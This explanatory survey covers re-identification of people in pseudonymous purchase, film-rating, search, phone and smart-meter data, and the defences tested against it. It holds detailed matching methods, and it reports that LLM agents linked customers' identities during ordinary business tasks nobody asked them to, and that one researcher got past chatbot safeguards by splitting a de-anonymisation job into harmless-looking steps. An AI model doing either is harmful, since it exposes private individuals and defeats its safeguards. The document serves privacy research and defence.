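Tournier and de Montjoye offer several possible reasons but don't test them. The most obvious is that the phone records have nearly 100 times as many data points as the grocery data. That ratio overstates the difference, because one grocery data point is a whole basket and one phone data point is a single place and hour. Still, a customer with ten orders leaves little data.

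Baskets may also be less distinctive than movements. The researchers cite evidence that online shoppers mostly buy from the first page of each product category, which would make their baskets more alike. Grocery habits may also be less stable. People tend to live and work in the same places for months, but many buy groceries online only to supplement trips to ordinary shops, and circumstances affect when they do so.

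On the phone data, nearly everyone the model failed to rank first was still in the top 50, but on the grocery data one shopper in five was not. This suggests that shoppers divide fairly sharply into those whose habits identify them and those whose baskets in one period do little to predict their baskets in the next. Such a division would also explain why the confidence score worked slightly better on the grocery data, even though the model was less accurate there overall.

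A place in the top 50 can still help an attacker because it narrows 85,000 candidates to 50. One more fact about the target, such as neighbourhood or age, might then be enough to pick the right one if the file includes it.

### What happens in a larger file

A larger file contains more people with similar habits, so the success rate should fall as the file grows. Tournier and de Montjoye found that it fell slowly on both datasets and that each additional person made less difference than the one before.

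The published rankings allow a rough check of how file size affects the success rate for groceries. If someone keeps the target and a random tenth of the other records, about 8,500 people remain. A target in first place stays there. A target in fifth place moves up to first only if all four people ahead drop out, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 4, or about 66%. Applying the same reasoning to every rank gives a success rate of between 69% and 75% among 8,500 shoppers. Growing the file tenfold, to 85,000, therefore lowers the success rate by between 3 and 10 percentage points.

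Supermarket loyalty schemes can have millions of members. Tournier and de Montjoye fitted a cubic in the logarithm of the population to their results, and the curve followed the measured points very closely. They concluded that the attack would probably remain accurate in most practical settings.

Later work gives grounds for caution about extending such a curve. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, looked for a way to predict success in a large population from tests on a small one. They began with exact matching, where the attacker's chance of success is one divided by the number of people who share the known details. The expected success rate, κ, is the average of these chances:

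κ = (1/n) Σ 1/sᵢ

Here n is the number of people in the file, and sᵢ is the number who share person i's details, including person i. In the researchers' model, the entropy of the details the attacker knows and what they call tail complexity determine how κ changes as n grows. Tail complexity describes how heavily the population is weighted towards rare combinations of details. When rare combinations are plentiful, many people remain recognisable even in a huge population.

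An identification method's success rate can fall sharply as the group grows. The researchers give the example of a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. Their model predicts that it would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. They also predict that the success rate of a system that recognises authors by their writing style would fall rapidly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. By contrast, they estimate that one facial recognition system would still identify 62% of people from a single photograph if it searched the faces of all 7.53 billion people in the world.

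Profiling attacks don't satisfy the assumptions behind the formula, because people never repeat their habits exactly. Rocher and colleagues found that the model still predicted the attacks' results reasonably well. With results from a tenth of each population, its typical error was about 10 percentage points across 58 sets of machine-learning results, and just under 3 points for five methods of recognising phone users by their movements.

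In their supplement, Rocher and colleagues also test a quadratic in the logarithm of the population, which is closely related to the 2022 curve. On the same five phone methods, its error was about 7 points when fitted to results from a tenth of the population, 17 points when fitted to results from a twentieth, and under 1 point when fitted to all the results. A curve that fits the measured range very closely can therefore still predict poorly for a population ten or twenty times larger.

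Rocher and colleagues used the Instacart data, with 131,208 customers, but only for matching on known products, so they offer no forecast for grocery habits. As a rough estimate, the model would identify between 49% and 59% of shoppers in a scheme with 8.5 million members if each tenfold increase in the number of shoppers reduced the success rate by the same proportion as the step from 8,500 to 85,000. The true figure could be well below that if the decline speeds up, as it does in the 10,000-person example.

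Rocher and colleagues note that some people remain identifiable even at a success rate of 5%. In grocery data, these would probably be the people who regularly buy unusual things.

### From Instacart to a loyalty card

The attacker's information and the file both came from Instacart, so a particular brand of gluten-free bread had the same product code and aisle in both, and the customer chose it from the same online catalogue. An attacker with Ruth's receipts from another chain would have to work out which products correspond. Ruth might also buy different things at the two shops, such as cat food at one and wine at the other. Tournier and de Montjoye expect the model to work with other types of information about a target, provided the information is related to what the file records. They did not test this on their phone data, for ethical, legal and contractual reasons.

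The experiment also left out roughly half of the customers in Instacart's release, because they had placed fewer than ten orders. Shorter histories give less reliable histograms, so these customers are probably harder to recognise. If the model recognised none of them, its success rate across all customers would be about 32%.

In other respects, a supermarket loyalty card could expose people more than Instacart's file did. Many shoppers visit a supermarket every week, which would produce about twice as many baskets as the Instacart average. The card record also includes the exact time and the shop's address, so a profile could combine what Ruth buys with where and when she buys it. The phone results suggest that places are particularly revealing, although a loyalty card records fewer places in a week than a phone does.

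Tournier and de Montjoye's model returned a customer code rather than a name, and they used the codes to check whether it had found the right person. In a real attack, the name would come with the auxiliary information. Ruth's flatmate already knows whose order confirmations are in the email account, so finding the matching code is enough. The terms that Instacart (2017) attached to the data forbid users from trying to identify anyone in it, but they don't make the records less distinctive.

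An attacker with a list of named customers might do better than 65%. Tournier and de Montjoye's model matches one target at a time, so it can assign the same record to two different people. Gadotti and colleagues describe methods that compare every named record with every coded one and then find the best overall assignment. If Ruth and her neighbour both resemble participant 20417, such a method can assign that record to the better match and find a different record for the other person. A retailer's former business partner could have such a list, but a flatmate would not.

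### How much the training adds

In their article, Tournier and de Montjoye compare the trained model with simpler methods only on phone locations, where it beat the best alternative by 13.6 percentage points. If the difference were the same for groceries, an untrained comparison of histograms would identify about 52% of the 85,000 shoppers.

That figure is a guess, and the real difference could be larger or smaller. Training might matter more for groceries because there is less data about each person, which makes it more important to focus on the habits that distinguish people. But a simple method that counts shared products and gives more weight to rare ones might do very well, since more than half of a typical basket is products the customer has bought before.

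Anyone with the Instacart files could set every Λ to ½, so that all the histograms have equal weight, and run the search again. This would show how much of the risk comes from the shopping habits themselves, which a retailer exposes whenever it shares long histories, and how much depends on the attacker's skill with machine learning.

More recent studies of purchase data have mostly addressed other questions. *Reidentification Risk in Panel Data* examines market research panels and finds that, across 15 categories of frequently bought goods, between 17% and 94% of panellists face a high risk of re-identification from their unique purchase histories. The attack it considers is a form of matching, because it links records of the same purchases. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* uses a newer set of purchases to predict customers' traits but does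 not try to identify the customers.

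## Film ratings and search logs: identification by language-model agents

Tournier and de Montjoye had to design and train a special model to recognise Instacart shoppers by their habits. People without those skills may now be able to ask a general-purpose system to identify someone. An *LLM agent* is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that can run code, read files or search the web over many steps. Researchers have tried such agents on film ratings, search histories and online posts. Film ratings are the most like purchases, and the agents' results on them can be compared with those of a strong older method.

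### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. Netflix replaced each subscriber's name with a code and listed the films that person had rated, with the date and number of stars, from one to five, for each. The company said subscribers probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

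*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a few ratings were usually enough to find someone's record. The alterations to the published ratings gave little protection. When the researchers compared two acquaintances' real rating histories with the published versions, only 1 of 306 ratings differed for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

The method is a matching attack that can work even when some of the attacker's information is wrong. The attacker knows a few films that the target rated, along with the approximate dates and scores. A program checks every record in the file and adds points for each known film it finds, with more points if the rating and date are close. The method involves no machine learning, because the researchers chose the formula and its settings by hand.

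Rare films earn more points than popular ones. A film that n subscribers have rated gets the weight

w = 1 / ln(n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same rule can be applied to purchases. An item with 10 buyers has a weight of 1/2.30, or 0.43, and an item with 100,000 buyers has a weight of 1/11.51, or 0.09. The rare item therefore counts five times as much.

Suppose a colleague believes that Ruth Hale bought milk, cat food and an unusual brand of gluten-free flour, and the file contains two candidates.

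| Item | Buyers | Weight | In record A? | In record B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 100,000 | 0.09 | yes | no |
| Cat food | 1,000 | 0.14 | yes | no |
| Unusual flour | 10 | 0.43 | no | yes |
| **Total score** | | | **0.23** | **0.43** |

Record B has the higher weighted score, although record A has more shared items. The record with the higher weighted score is usually the better guess. Ruth could have bought her milk and cat food at another shop that week, whereas only ten people in the file bought the flour.

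Like the grocery model, the program tests a match by the gap between the best and second-best scores, here measured in standard deviations of all the scores. If the gap is 1.5 or less, the program reports no match.

With eight known ratings, two of them completely wrong, and dates that could be 14 days out, the method picked out 99% of subscribers. Two correct ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, they reduced the information the attacker still needed from 19 bits to about three, which is enough to choose between eight equally likely candidates.

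Dates helped a great deal, but the method could work without them if the films were not too popular. When the attacker had no dates and knew eight films outside the 500 most rated, two of them wrong, 84% of subscribers were still unique. 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500.

The published file covered only about one in eight Netflix subscribers, so the study is open to the same objection about samples as the card-payment study. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting each target's record and running the search again. The program usually reported no match, which was correct. This is good evidence against the objection for film ratings, because the other subscribers in the file should be much like those outside it.

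To see whether they could attach names to the records, the researchers searched the Netflix file for a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film website. They found two very strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best record. For nearly all the other users, the best match led by no more than 2 standard deviations. Nobody could confirm the two matches, and the researchers call the exercise a proof of concept that doesn't show what share of IMDb users they could identify.

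Narayanan and Shmatikov expected the method to work on purchases too. Even a very keen Amazon customer buys only a tiny fraction of the catalogue, and unpopular items are so numerous that they make up most of the entries in such files, so nearly everyone has bought a few things that hardly anyone else has.

### The same search with general instructions

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the Netflix problem to two agents, one using OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other Anthropic's Claude 4.5, both models from 2025. The researchers drew 1,000 subscribers at random from the Netflix file and repeated this three times. For each subscriber, they copied two to eight ratings and added errors by changing half of the ratings by one star and shifting the dates by up to 21 days in either direction.

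The agent received these unreliable clues, the 1,000 coded records and a general instruction to compare films, ratings, dates and overall patterns. It could write and run code but not search the web. Ko and colleagues also ran the 2008 method on the same pools with the same clues.

| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
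| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With two known ratings, GPT-5 did much better than the older method, but Claude 4.5 did slightly worse. Claude's results varied by about 19 percentage points across the three pools, compared with 5 for GPT-5. The researchers read through the failures and found that Claude often left several candidates unresolved. GPT-5 more often used small clues, such as which date was closer, to choose one.

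With four ratings, both agents were still a few points ahead of the third method. With six or eight, all three methods identified almost everyone, and the differences between them were smaller than the variation in the agents' results between pools.

GPT-5's lead with two ratings may be partly due to how the researchers set up the older method. The version that scored 56.0% accepted dates only if they were within 14 days, but the errors ran up to 21 days, so it would have rejected about a third of the correct dates. The version with a 21-day limit scored 60.2%, which reduces GPT-5's lead from 23 points to 19. The older method also gives no answer when the best record is only slightly ahead. That is sensible in real life, but every target in this test was in the pool, so giving no answer could only lower the score. Always naming the best match might have brought the older method closer to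 GPT-5.

The pools were also about 480 times smaller than the full Netflix file. Suppose two vague ratings fit one person in 5,000. In a pool of 1,000, the chance that no stranger fits is about 82%. Among all 480,189 subscribers, about 96 strangers would fit, and in a loyalty scheme with 8.5 million members, about 1,700 would. An agent that runs code can easily search a large file, but it can't tell which of hundreds of people is the right one when their records fit the clues equally well.

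### Identifying people without being asked

Ko and colleagues also tested whether an agent might link a coded record to a known person while working on a different task. Their benchmark, InferLink, consists of pairs of small invented tables, one listing known people and the other listing coded records. Each table has ten records, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, three of them broad and two containing rarer details.

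In one case, a company has its customers' purchase histories and a separate log of anonymous product reviews. In one version, the user asks the agent a normal business question, such as whether people who write reviews spend more. In other versions, which use the same data, the user asks the agent to find anyone who is in both tables, or to find a particular customer among the anonymous reviewers.

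The results below show how many times each model linked the right person in the 20 pairs of tables that describe personal traits and habits, such as the types of product people buy and how often they ask for refunds.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a business question | 9 | 3 | 16 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Find a particular customer | 15 | 19 | 20 |

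These numbers measure the agents' willingness to identify people more than their ability to do it. With ten records on each side and a pair of rare details that fit only one person, someone with a spreadsheet could probably find the link too. Real tables would contain near-duplicates, which Ko and colleagues left out on purpose. The result in the first row is surprising because the user hadn't asked for anyone's identity.

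This matters for companies that keep pseudonymous data next to their own customer lists. A brand might receive a pseudonymous extract from a supermarket and promise not to identify anyone in it. If one of its analysts then asks an agent to combine the extract with the brand's customer list, the agent might match individuals as a step in the calculation, and the analyst could break the brand's promise without meaning to.

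Instructions can prevent much of this. Ko and colleagues told the agents not to link records across the two tables and to offer group statistics instead. Averaged over all types of table, Claude's rate of linking people during ordinary business tasks fell from 77% to 7%, while its task completion fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked for a particular customer, the instructions cut Claude's linking rate from 98% to 3%, but its completion of the legitimate part of the work fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's completion fell much less, from 87% to 82%. Such instructions protect against accidents, but someone who wants to identify a customer can leave them out.

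### Search histories

An attacker can identify someone from a list of film ratings only by comparing it with ratings already linked to a name. Search histories can identify people without that comparison because people type in places, jobs and interests that an agent can look up. In 2006, the internet company AOL published its users' searches with codes in place of names, and one woman's searches about her neighbourhood helped reveal who she was.

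Ko and colleagues gave some of these histories to an agent that used Google's Gemini model and could search the web. They started with people who had made more than 200 searches, and used a language model to remove histories in which users seemed to have typed their own names. From the rest, they picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent proposed identities, and the researchers counted a match only if they could support it with public evidence.

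Ko and colleagues counted 10 matches among the 40 histories. They had chosen those histories for being rich in clues, so the result doesn't show that an agent could identify a quarter of AOL's users. No list of correct answers exists, so the 10 matches are well supported but not certain. The researchers did not give the same histories to human investigators, so the test doesn't show how many a patient person could have identified.

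Search data can identify people without any AI. In July 2026, the European Commission set out how Google must anonymise search data before sharing it with rival search engines. Google must remove user codes and filter out searches that contain rare words or names. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined six months of data that Google had treated this way. About 44% of the Irish search records had a unique combination of wording, day, area, language and device type.

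They then looked for simple text patterns, much as one might search a document for anything shaped like a phone number. This led them to dozens of private individuals. They could sometimes also link several searches by the same person, although the file had no user codes. Ko and colleagues removed the easy cases first because an agent is more useful when identifying someone requires combining many small clues from different searches.

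### Matching people by what they write

The largest gains over older methods come from online posts. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that matches the same person's writing in two places. It works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads someone's posts and writes a short profile that covers things like location, work and interests.
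2. **Search.** A second model converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system uses these to pick the closest 15 or 100 candidates.
3. **Verify.** A language model compares the candidates with the target and chooses the likeliest. In two of the tests, it could also choose none, and a stronger model then checked the choice.
4. **Set a threshold.** The system gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker ignores matches below a chosen level.

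Such a system is hard to test because nobody can check a guess about someone who is truly anonymous. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen's summary for general readers, describes two ways the team got around this. They removed the identifying details from accounts whose owners had publicly linked them to their real names. They also split single accounts in two and tried to match the halves.

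The researchers measured *recall*, the share of people the system matched correctly, at a fixed *precision*, the share of its matches that were right. At 99% precision, one match in 100 is wrong.

| Test | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit users' film posts in different communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
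| Reddit users' posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | near 0% | about 33% |

The older method in the table, a version of the Netflix attack, was badly suited to the first test because it needs data in fixed columns. The researchers therefore reduced each person to 332 possible attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. Much of what makes someone recognisable in conversation doesn't fit into those columns. The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% therefore shows how much a system can gain by reading free text, not that language models are hundreds of times better at comparing tables.

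The film test is a closer comparison. Lermen and colleagues used a language model to turn each user's posts into lists of film titles, estimated ratings and dates, and say that both methods worked from the same lists. But they also describe a final check in which the stronger model reads the full profile text, so remarks about an actor or a scene may account for some of its advantage.

Even with that help, the system identified few people, mainly because it had little to work with. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. Recall rose steeply with the number of films in common:

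| Films in common | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 48.1% | 17.0% |

These rates are far below those in the Netflix tests, where the known ratings came from the target's own record. A Reddit user may praise a film in one community and mention it months later in another, and the system has to estimate the star ratings from the tone of the comments.

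In all three tests, every target had a match among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. The data can't support a claim that precise. To keep that precision, the system could make a false match for only about one in a million of the targets without a match, and the researchers tested 5,000 such targets. A system that made no mistakes in 5,000 attempts could still have a true error rate of around 1 in 2,000, in which case nearly all its matches would be wrong.

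### What identification costs

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, at a much lower cost. In one experiment, they gave an agent edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web for their names. It correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. These users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they are probably easier to find than most.

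Other studies report similar costs or speeds:

- Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave an agent simulated phone locations centred on the real home and work addresses of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. It named 18 of them correctly and one incorrectly. Each attempt took about 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, or $5.35 per correct name.
- Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested newer models on 822 invented interviews based on real people with a public presence online. The five best set-ups named 47–48% of them and took between 41 and 258 seconds each on average. Two of the five used models that anyone can download and run, so no company can watch for misuse or switch them off.

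Neither study measured how long a person would need for the same work. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) does compare an agent with people, but on a different task. The agent starts with a named volunteer and collects what it can find online about the person's family, relationships and location. It matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Such profiling could give an attacker more auxiliary information about someone they already have in mind, but it doesn't attach a name to a coded record.

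Identifying people in anonymized data also takes less skill than it used to. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary chatbot tools and a few plain-language requests to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to the interviewees' published work. Li got past the tools' safeguards against such requests by splitting the job into steps that looked harmless.

Trying to identify a whole population would be expensive, since a million attempts at $2.24 each would cost over $2 million. But the price gives almost no protection to one person whom a former partner, an employer or a journalist wants to find.

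### What carries over to a till record

None of these studies gave an agent real purchase histories. InferLink's invented tables include purchases, but they are tiny, and its results don't separate the shopping cases from the others. Any conclusion about loyalty cards therefore has to come from data that only partly resemble loyalty-card records.

The Netflix file is the best guide to shopper data because, like a loyalty extract, it has a lasting code for each person, a date for each event and many items that few people choose. But an attacker who knows any of a shopper's purchases will often know more than two, since one till receipt may list 20 products, along with the shop and the exact time. With that much information, simple matching already finds almost everyone, so an agent can add little accuracy. An agent could make more difference when someone has only a vague memory, for example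 that Ruth bought cat food and birthday candles sometime in early March. GPT-5's advantage with two unreliable ratings suggests that it might cope better with such clues, at least in a small file.

The results on posts and searches apply much less to till records, which contain no opinions, life stories or typed questions. The phone-location test also involved no free text, but the agent worked out where people lived and looked up the addresses in public registers and directories. A loyalty record gives the addresses of shops rather than homes, and no public register lists who bought gluten-free bread at Station Road on 2 March. An agent that had only the coded extract and the web would have little to search for. Online shops could be an exception if their files also include product reviews or search queries.

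For a file of purchases, agents mainly change who can carry out an attack. The Netflix method is a short formula, and a competent programmer could have applied it to a loyalty extract at any time since 2008. After writing the code once, the programmer could have searched for any number of shoppers with almost no extra work. An agent saves the work of writing the code, which matters most to somebody like Ruth's colleague, who can't program and is interested in only one person. Investigations on the open web used to require new human effort for every target, so the work an agent saves there grows with the number of targets.

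Agents might also help an attacker whose receipts come from a different chain than the coded extract, a case the grocery experiment did not cover. The attacker would have to match thousands of product descriptions across the two chains, such as "GF WHT LOAF 400G" with "gluten-free white bread". Language models are well suited to this. If they do it reliably, old receipts from one chain could help an attacker search another chain's records.

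## Defences tested: new codes, grouping and noise

An attacker can recognise someone in a file of payments, groceries or film ratings when the person's code stays the same long enough for a distinctive record to build up. A company that shares such data can change the codes regularly, alter records until several look alike, or publish only figures with random noise added. Shoppers can also take steps themselves. Most of these measures make the data less useful, because researchers and marketers want the same long, detailed histories that expose people.

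### Changing the code

If a supermarket shares its customers' purchases but gives each customer a new code every month, a year of Ruth Hale's shopping becomes twelve separate records with no common code. A colleague who saw her at the till on 2 March can still find her March record, but can't use its code to find the others. To find her April record, the colleague must know something she bought in April or work out which April record shows the same habits.

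Researchers have trained neural networks, models with thousands of adjustable numbers, to link records by habit in this way, though the two studies described here did not use shopping data. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) used the calls and texts of 43,606 mobile phone subscribers. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye, 2024) used hourly electricity and gas readings from British homes.

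Both networks turn one week of a person's data into a short list of numbers, which serves as that person's profile for the week. Both learn from a rule called *triplet loss*, which compares three profiles at a time: one week from a person, another week from the same person, and a week from someone else. For each triplet, the loss is

loss = max(0, d(own) − d(other) + λ)

d(own) is the distance between the person's two profiles, d(other) is the distance from the first profile to the stranger's, and λ is a safety margin. Suppose d(own) is 0.4, d(other) is 0.5 and λ is 0.2. The stranger's profile is further away by 0.1, only half the required margin, so the loss is 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Once the distances reach 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network. Over many triplets, the profiles of each person's weeks move closer together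 and further from other people's. The smart-meter team always chose the most similar stranger in each batch, because the network would learn little from telling apart two very different homes.

In the phone study, the attacker had a week of calls and texts by the target and the target's contacts, and searched for the target in an earlier week. All the codes differed between the two weeks, including those of the contacts. The network identified the right person 52.4% of the time when the weeks were adjacent and 24.3% of the time when they were 20 weeks apart. It did worse in weeks with a national holiday, when people break their routines. When the attacker had only the target's own calls and texts, the success rate was 14.7% for adjacent weeks and 5.8% after 20 weeks. Loyalty records contain no contacts, so these lower figures may better indicate how well the attack would work on shopper data.

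The smart-meter network linked 54.5% of 5,139 homes from one week to the next using electricity alone, and another version linked 73.4% using electricity and gas. The attacker didn't need old records of the homes under attack, because a network trained on one group of homes linked 52.2% of a different group. Among 67,309 homes, the success rate fell to 29.2%.

Training made a large difference on these data. When Cretu and colleagues compared the hourly electricity readings directly, without a trained model, they linked 5.2% of homes. The best earlier method, which also used machine learning, linked 14.7%. Direct comparison probably does badly because cooking dinner an hour later than usual changes a household's hourly readings, even though its routine has barely changed.

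Less frequent code changes gave the attacker more data under each code. The researchers repeated the test on several pairs of periods and averaged the results:

| How long each code lasts | Linked by electricity | Linked by electricity and gas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| 2 weeks | 73.6% | 84.8% |
| 4 weeks | 84.2% | 90.2% |

An attacker can also join several weeks. Joining four weeks takes three correct links, so the chance of success is about 16% (0.545 × 0.545 × 0.545). After that, a monthly electricity bill is almost always enough to attach a name, according to earlier work that the researchers cite. The best earlier method would have rebuilt only 0.3% of these months. A data platform run by the United Nations humanitarian office accepts risks of up to 5%, so weekly codes would have met its limit against the earlier method but not against the new network.

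The 16% figure is based on the assumption that every home is equally easy to link. In the phone study, the network recognised some people in far more weeks than expected by chance. If homes vary in the same way, the attacker would rebuild more than 16% of the months, and the same predictable households would be exposed repeatedly.

Changing the codes also makes the data less useful. With weekly codes, nobody can tell from the file whether a household used less energy the month after a price rise. Rounding the readings was a poor alternative. Rounding to two significant digits barely affected the attack. Rounding to one digit cut the success rate on electricity from 54.5% to 30.0%, but it turned most readings into 0, 0.1 or 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which is too coarse to detect a saving of a few per cent.

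### What a new loyalty account would hide

A week of smart-meter data contains 168 hourly readings, but a week of grocery data may contain only one or two baskets. Weekly codes should therefore protect shoppers better than electricity customers, although neither study tested this. Codes that last for months may not protect shoppers well. The Instacart experiment split each customer's orders into two periods, which is equivalent to changing everyone's code once, and the model still linked 65% of customers across the two periods.

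In the PWS Cup, an annual Japanese contest, teams anonymise a file and then attack one another's versions. The 2017 contest tested changing codes on purchases. Teams worked on the orders of 500 customers of a British online gift shop and could give each customer a new code every month. Kikuchi (2021) reports in *Reidentification Risk from Pseudonymized Customer Payment History* that the results suggest re-identification becomes more likely the longer a code stays unchanged. This agrees with the smart-meter results, and the reason is the same in Kikuchi's mathematical model, where more purchases under one code make a customer's set of products easier to recognise.

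The contest's scoring probably understated the danger. Kikuchi explains in *匿名化リスク評価コンテスト PWS Cupの8年間* ("Eight years of the PWS Cup") that attackers scored a success only if they guessed a customer's code correctly in every month. An attacker who guessed Ruth's code correctly in eleven months out of twelve would have scored nothing for her, despite learning what she bought in those eleven months.

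Ruth gets less protection from opening a new account on her own than she would if the supermarket changed everyone's codes at once. Suppose her old card stops on Saturday and a new one starts on Monday at the same shop, on Station Road. If only 15 of the chain's 8.5 million members opened accounts there that week, the retailer can compare her old habits with 15 new records instead of millions. It may not need to compare habits at all if she gives the same phone number or pays with the same debit card.

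She could make the link harder to find by using both cards for a few months, so that no account ends just as another begins. Buying less with each card and visiting a different branch at different times would also help. Rare products are the hardest problem because she may have no good substitute for her unusual brand of gluten-free flour.

### Making shopping trips look alike

K-anonymity worked on Californian hospital stays partly because the file had no codes linking one stay to another. In *Reidentification Risk in Panel Data*, Li, Schneider, Yu and Gupta adapt k-anonymity to household purchase panels. Manufacturers and retailers buy the panel data in coded form, and the two main American providers jointly run a panel of about 120,000 households.

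The attacker might be a supermarket employee who can see named customers' purchases of one type of product. If one of those shopping trips matches a single household on the panel, the employee can read what the household bought from competitors, and often its income and size as well. Among the households the researchers could single out by their salty snack purchases at one shop, 20% had bought beer at another and 2% had bought cigarettes.

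The researchers describe each trip by the week and the number of packs bought of each of the ten best-selling brands. They count a household as identifiable if at least one of its trips is unique. By this measure, which they call unicity, the share of identifiable buyers ranged from 14.4% for mayonnaise to 64% for fizzy drinks. The card-payment study used the same word for a different measure, which drew the purchases known to the attacker at random. The panel measure counts a household even if the attacker is unlikely to know about its one unusual trip.

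Li and colleagues argue that even these figures understate the risk, because identifying one household can expose others. They give an example with four households that buy two brands of crisps:

| Household | Trips: (week, packs of Lay's, packs of Ruffles) |
|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 2), (2, 0, 1), (2, 2, 0) |
| B | (2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1), (3, 0, 2) |
| C | (2, 0, 1), (2, 2, 1), (3, 1, 0) |
| D | (3, 1, 0), (3, 0, 2) |

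At first only A has a unique trip, (2, 2, 2), so unicity is 25%. But an attacker who identifies A can cross out all of A's trips. That leaves (2, 2, 0) unique to B and (2, 0, 1) unique to C. Once the attacker crosses out B's and C's trips too, only D's remain. The researchers call the total share of shoppers exposed "snowballing unicity", and in this example it is 100%. Across the 15 types of product, it ranged from 17% to 94%.

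The higher figures apply to an attacker who knows a great deal. To find D, the attacker must first know the right trips by A, B and C, which a retailer might know but a neighbour would not. The researchers call this a worst case, and they also offer a more cautious score for each household. For a household found in the first round, the score is the share of its different trips that are unique in that round. For a household found in a later round, they multiply that share by the average score from the round before. A scores 1/3, because one of its three trips is unique, and the other three households each score 1/9. In the real data, people who bought more and switched brands more often had higher scores.

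Like the 90% figure in the card-payment study, both measures are calculated for an attacker who knows the target is in the file. The researchers' most detailed test covers only 1,009 households that bought snacks at one shop in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, and many customers outside the panel may have made the same trips.

To protect the panel, the researchers change as few purchases as possible, by as little as possible. In the example, they reduce the Ruffles in A's first trip from two packs to one. That trip becomes (2, 2, 1), which B and C also have, so every trip in the file now belongs to at least two households. For the real data, a program searches for the smallest total change that makes every trip match trips by at least k−1 other households. An exact search would take too long, so the program splits the data into five parts and solves each separately.

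The altered data remained useful. With k set to 7, the program changed 3.3% of the entries. The brands' market shares were off by 1.2% of their true values on average, and the estimated effects of price and promotions on brand choice were off by 8.8%. Customers appeared about 11% less sensitive to price than in the original data. Deleting the unusual trips instead would have removed 55% of the records.

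The method protects against an attacker who knows one trip, but each household's code still links all its trips. In the altered example, (2, 0, 1) belongs to A and C, and (2, 2, 0) belongs to A and B. Only A has both, so someone who knows those two trips can still identify A. With loyalty cards, many attackers would know more than one trip.

### Testing altered records against human attackers

A year before the contest on changing codes, the 2016 PWS Cup tested a wider range of alterations on the same gift shop's data. Fifteen teams each received a year of purchases by 400 customers. They could replace codes, change or shuffle values, delete purchases and add false ones. Programs then measured how much each altered file differed from the original, for instance in sales by country or in the products that people often bought together.

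In the final, each team had an hour to attack the others' files. Kikuchi's *Study from Data Anonymization Competition of Online Retail Data* reports that the attackers matched an average of 188 of the 400 customers, or 47%, to the right records. In the best-protected file, they matched 22%. The attackers had the complete original data, so a colleague or thief with less information would probably match fewer customers.

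The organisers' own attack programs identified only 18% of customers on average. Murakami's *Quantifying the Risk of Re-identification in Data Anonymization Competition* describes these programs, which were simple. The most successful in the preliminary round counted each customer's purchases, sorted the original and altered files by that count, and paired the customers in order. Others compared total spending or average purchase times. The teams then devised better attacks. A company that tries only a few standard attacks on its data may therefore greatly underestimate the risk of re-identification.

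Many teams also forgot to replace the customer numbers, so one of Murakami's programs came third out of 13 in the preliminary round just by checking whether a number was the same in both files.

Other teams could exploit the scoring by leaving every purchase history intact but declaring that each one now belonged to a different customer. All the totals would stay correct, and an attacker who recognised Ruth's purchases would be marked wrong, even though anyone could still read her history. To prevent this, the organisers compared each customer's real set of products with the set now assigned to them, using the Jaccard distance. This is the share of products in the two sets combined that appear in only one of them. If two sets contain five different products in total and share only one, the distance is 0.8. The organisers rejected files with an average distance above 0.7.

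### Noise with a limit on what it reveals

The contest could show only how well a file resisted the attacks that people tried. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn, including one that nobody has invented yet. It requires that the published result be almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. For any result R, and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, the rule is

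P(R from D) ≤ e^ε × P(R from D′)

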